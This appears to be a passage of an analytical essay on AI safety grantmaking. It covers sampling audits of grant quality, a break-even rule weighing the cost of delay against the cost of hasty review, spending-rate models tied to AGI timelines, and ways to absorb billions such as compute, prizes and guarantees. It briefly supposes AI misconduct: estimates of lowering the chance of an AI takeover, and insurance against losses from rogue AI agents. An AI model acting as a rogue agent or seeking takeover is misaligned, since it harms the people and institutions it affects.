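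Suppose a funder makes 75 grants a year averaging $3.2 million, like the ones in Coefficient's database for 2026. It has a sample of 20 reviewed, four of them twice. If each review takes 120 hours at $150 an hour, the 24 reviews cost $432,000, or less than 0.2% of the $240 million in grants.

The funder can learn something about its mistakes by reviewing 20 grants, but the sample is too small to measure quality. If reviewers thought five of the 20 were poor, the true share of poor grants could be from about 10% to 50%. To be fairly sure of detecting a doubling from 15% to 30%, the funder would need about 120 reviews from each period. Few AI safety funders make that many large grants, so several would have to use the same questions and pool their results.

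The quality of small grants is easier to measure because a funder such as BlueDot Impact makes so many of them. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen grants for half a day each would take 50 days. If 25 were poor, the share of poor grants overall would probably be between 17% and 35%. This kind of audit would suit a funder that can't investigate each grant beforehand.

A funder that audits a sample of its grants could also drop some of the approvals it requires beforehand, as in Pakistan. But it should keep basic checks on identity and conflicts of interest, because the SBA's experience suggests they are much harder to do after the money is paid out.

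Independent reviewers would be hard to find in such a small field, where many people depend on the same few funders. Reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or policy evaluation, would be more detached but understand less of the work. A funder could pair a reviewer from the field with one from outside it, at some extra cost. Publishing a harsh review could also damage a small group that took a reasonable risk, so the grantee's reply matters.

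The other difficulty is that no authority can make a private funder do any of this. Unlike the Indonesian villages and Brazilian towns, a foundation can decline, and the funders with the weakest grants have the most reason to. Large donors could make sampling a condition of giving through a fund, but they would still have to wait for the results. If a funder started writing down predictions this month, its first sample would be due in mid-2028.

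## When is it worth spending faster at lower quality?

The heads of some AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. For a funder who believes them, audit results due in mid-2028 may come too late. A hurried grant is better than a careful one made later if waiting would reduce the grant's value more than haste would.

### The case for speed

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, reports that several independent methods now give earlier dates for AGI than they used to, and that the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. Reasonable experts still disagree, but if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations the review recommends won't be ready in time.

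To illustrate Coefficient Giving's point about calendar time, suppose a project does the same amount of good every year until transformative AI arrives, and none afterwards. If that is three years away, starting a year late loses a third of the value. If the group also needs a year to hire before it achieves anything, it has only two useful years, and a year's delay loses half.

If much more money is coming, the best projects will soon have funders, and a dollar given later will buy less. This is a reason to spend faster whatever one's views about AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that donors with cash today should probably spend faster to cover the period before the new money arrives. Coefficient is doing the same in global health. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations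 for 2027–2028*, explains that global health funders do most good when they smooth their giving over time, so that someone funds the cheapest opportunities every year. A donor who expects much more money to arrive in 2028 should therefore give more in 2027, though this reasoning fails if the money doesn't come.

Two models estimate how much of their money AI safety funders should spend each year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled a single funder who controls all the money in the field and can buy research, buy influence over AI developers, or invest the money and keep some for a last-minute push when AI is clearly close. The best plan in the model was to spend 25 to 35% of the money a year given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and 5 to 15% given a 50% chance by 2050. The simpler model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now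 vs. Later?* gave only 5% a year, even for a ten-year timeline.

These figures are too far apart to use for setting a budget, and a commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that errors in the model made its numbers unreliable. Still, actual spending is below both figures. A mid-2026 post, *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion in donations this year, and that more than $100 billion in today's terms will ever be available. That is a spending rate of less than 2%, although donors can't yet sell many of the shares included in the total.

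### The case for waiting

A funder who waits may know more, have more staff and be able to buy better research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how to pace AI development, describes the trade-off for research. Stronger AI models make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves no protection against the hazards of earlier models. A funder should therefore be more willing to delay funding for methods that will work only on this year's models than for methods that should last.

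*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a world where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one where this takes until 2035. In the first, skilled people are scarcer than money, and it's hard to see how tens of billions of dollars could be spent usefully in so little time. In the second, funders can build organisations gradually and may later be able to use as many automated researchers as they can pay for. Forethought concludes that researchers and policy experts who can act now should probably concentrate on the short timeline, while funders have more influence on the longer one.

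That comparison deliberately ignores how likely each world is. A funder who thinks 2027 is much more probable could reasonably plan for it anyway. A funder can also combine spending now with saving, by paying for the good work that is ready and keeping the rest of the money for later.

Waiting also avoids promises that funders may be unable to keep. Redwood's new two-year grant will run out in 2028, and Redwood, having grown on $35 million a year, will need someone to renew it. If AI wealth hasn't arrived by then, Redwood could face the kind of stop that hurt young biologists after the NIH budget doubled. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher.

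### The break-even rule

Let d be the share of a grant's value lost to a year's delay, and q the share lost to haste. If a careful grant made today would do 100 units of good, a hurried grant made today does 100 × (1 − q), and a careful one made next year does 100 × (1 − d). The hurried grant does more good when q is smaller than d.

The value of d should account for what the money earns while the funder waits. If a project loses 20% of its value in a year but the money grows by 8%, the funder ends up with 0.80 × 1.08, or about 86% of the original value, so d is about 14%. This assumes that the extra money can buy work as good as the rest.

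The table extends the earlier example, leaving investment returns aside.

| Years until transformative AI | d, if the group is ready to start | d, if it needs a year to hire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |

In the worked example of hurried review, q was 40%, which justifies spending faster only in the top right corner of the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grants differed from the slower review by about 8% of the money. If q is roughly 8%, spending faster is worthwhile whenever AI is less than about 12 years away. The real q is probably higher, because that comparison left out some of the fast grants.

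A funder who is unsure when AI will arrive should calculate d from the expected number of useful years, not average the figures in the table. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in fifteen. A project that starts now would have nine useful years on average, and one that starts next year would have eight, so d is 11%. Averaging the separate figures for three and fifteen years would give 20%, which is too high because the longer scenario contains most of the useful years and so counts for more. A funder who thinks a year of work matters more when AI is close would set d higher.

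Most decisions about review involve delays of less than a year. If a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 33%, a six-week delay reduces it by about 4%. Even for a funder who expects transformative AI in three years, skipping reference calls to save six weeks is worthwhile only if the calls would have improved the grant by less than 4%.

The calculation is different when applications are waiting for a free grantmaker. An investigator who cuts the time per case from two months to one makes twelve grants a year instead of six. If the extra six would otherwise never get funded, the faster investigator does more good as long as the quality loss q is below 50%. At 40%, the twelve hurried grants are worth 7.2 careful ones, so the funder gets 20% more good for twice the money. That might be acceptable to a funder with no better use for the money, but hiring a second investigator would allow twelve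 careful grants for the same money plus a salary.

So the same funder should hurry some grants and not others:

- **Researchers with other job offers.** Nearly all the value disappears if they take the other jobs, so the funder should decide in days and make the few calls that fit.
- **Renewals for groups with good records.** Staff leave if the money is late, and the funder already knows the work, so d is high and q is low.
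- **New institutes meant to last a decade.** A year's delay costs perhaps 10%, and choosing the wrong director costs far more. A small first payment gets most of the benefit of speed.
- **AI evaluation before a model's release.** Both d and q are high, and q can exceed 100% because a misleading test does harm. Speed suits teams that have already validated their test.
- **Policy campaigns that could backfire.** The cost of haste can again exceed the whole value of the grant. Unless a vote is close, the funder should wait.

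### How much money could the field use in 2028?

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much new money could reach AI safety and how much of it the field could use well. The model starts with $221.5 billion at the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders. It then estimates how much the owners can sell, what share they pay out each year, and what share of that goes to AI safety, narrowly defined.

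In the central case, which Chuzeville calls a scenario rather than a forecast, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 because both fortunes become easier to sell that year. It then stays flat until 2035. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money. About $20 billion accumulates unspent by the end of 2032, and the field's capacity doesn't catch up with annual funding until 2033.

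The funding estimate relies on generous assumptions about donors. The OpenAI Foundation would give AI safety $3.17 billion a year, more than three times what it has approved for all causes in 2026. The founders would give $3.68 billion, or 4.7% of their fortune. If they paid out a tenth of their fortune each year, almost half of that payout would have to go to AI safety, but *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that they will spend 17% of their wealth on good AI safety work. Applying that share to the payout would cut the 2028 total to about $4.5 billion.

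Other assumptions are too cautious. According to the Associated Press, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, over 40% more than in the model. The central estimate also excludes money from Anthropic's employees and its Public Benefit Fund.

The estimate of capacity matters just as much. Estimated capacity grows by about 49% a year on average between 2028 and 2035, while the NIH's budget grew by about 12% a year after inflation during its doubling. If AI safety's capacity grew by 30% a year instead, it wouldn't catch up until 2036, and the backlog would reach about $33 billion.

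But the starting point may be too low. Chuzeville puts AI safety funding at $220 million in 2025, less than half the $566 million in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Part of the gap may come from Chuzeville using a narrower definition or counting payments instead of commitments. If the bulletin is right and capacity in 2028 is still the same multiple of 2025 funding, the field could use $2.4 billion that year, and the backlog would peak at about $9 billion.

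The bulletin's total for 2026 is $1.85 billion in commitments, which already exceeds the model's limit for 2028. But funders will pay out much of that over several years. If they pay about 42% in the first year, as with the new Redwood and Epoch grants, that comes to roughly $0.8 billion, a little under the limit. If they commit the same amount in 2027 and again in 2028, the payments will overlap and reach about $1.8 billion a year, twice what Chuzeville considers responsible. It isn't clear from the totals whether the field can use more than the model allows or funders are about to pay for a lot of weak work.

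MacKenzie Scott's giving is an encouraging case from outside AI. She has given more than $26 billion in large, unrestricted gifts since 2019, and 90% of recipients in a three-year study reported stronger finances, expanded programmes and other gains, according to Fortune (2026). The large gifts clearly didn't ruin these charities. But more money nearly always strengthens a charity's finances, and the recipients were reporting on themselves. Scott also chose among existing charities in many fields, whereas AI safety groups are competing for the same few people.

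Donors can invest a backlog of money and use it later, so it isn't waste in itself. It matters most to people with short AI timelines. In Chuzeville's central case, the field would have used only about a quarter of the money on offer by the end of 2030.

### What could absorb billions?

Several proposals try to get round this limit by paying for something other than more researchers.

Computing power could absorb the most money. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* recommends spending most AI safety money on it, probably tens of billions of dollars, once AI systems can do much of the research themselves. The paper roughly estimates that an extra $1 billion for today's nonprofits lowers the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points, while the same money saved and spent on computing later lowers it by about 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 if the donor invests very well.

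If the guess of 0.04 is right, a grant now is still the better choice when haste destroys up to 73% of its value. At 0.1, the limit falls to 33%, and the hurried review in the worked example loses more than that. The author also warns that nobody may be willing to sell the computing later. The assumed returns are very optimistic too. The post estimates that funding nonprofits until superintelligence would cost $7 billion in today's money, assuming that investments double every year. With returns of 10%, five years of the same growth in spending would cost about $18 billion.

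The Counterfactual, a blog, argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but that media and politics can, because those industries already know how to spend the money. But its own examples involve smaller sums. Safety groups could match the AI industry's 2025 federal lobbying for $105 million, and Obama's 2012 re-election campaign cost $1.1 billion. Money also doesn't guarantee an audience, since the field's largest film sold only about 64,000 tickets in US cinemas. US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns, so money already in a foundation can't fund them.

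The blog also suggests hiring senior researchers from AI companies, and says most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. A thousand of them would cost up to $1 billion a year, the kind of sum the new donors will have. The risk is that much of the money would raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway, as Goolsbee found in physics.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, told Asterisk that universities could take $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. They could, but a $1 billion endowment paying out 5% a year supports $50 million of work a year. The donor has disbursed the money, but the field has used little of it, as with the EU loan funds that counted as spent before any firm had borrowed. An endowment suits a donor who worries about a crash, because it keeps a group going after the boom, but it's a poor choice for one who expects transformative AI in three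 years.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* proposes using the foundation's wealth as a guarantee, for example by backing insurers against losses from rogue AI agents so that hospitals and local governments can buy cover. A guarantee costs little unless something goes wrong, so the foundation wouldn't need to find billions of dollars' worth of grantees. But an AI disaster could also sink OpenAI's share price and leave the foundation poorest when the claims came in, so it would need to sell shares beforehand.

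Prizes are another way to avoid the hurry, because the funder announces the money now and judges the work when it exists. Delaney thinks in *AI safety prizes* that they suit problems where a solution is easy to check but the winner is hard to predict. The best example is a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Policy work is a bad fit, and so is alignment in general, since few people could agree in advance on what would count as solving it.

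Delaney adds that a donor whose investments are growing fast does better by paying later, and that AI systems might help with the judging by then. A commenter replied that the investment argument holds only if the donor's money grows faster than the researcher's. If both could double their money in a year, a researcher would value a £2 million prize next year the same as £1 million today.

Another suggestion in the comments is to reward whoever did most to make things go well in each year from 2027, with ten juries judging each year's work, each after a different interval. At $10 million a verdict, the scheme would cost $1 billion. The later juries would know far more than any grantmaker does now, but their prizes would come too late for a team that needs to pay salaries next month. Delaney suggests combining prizes with ordinary grants. A funder would still have to choose teams in advance,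 but with less money at stake.
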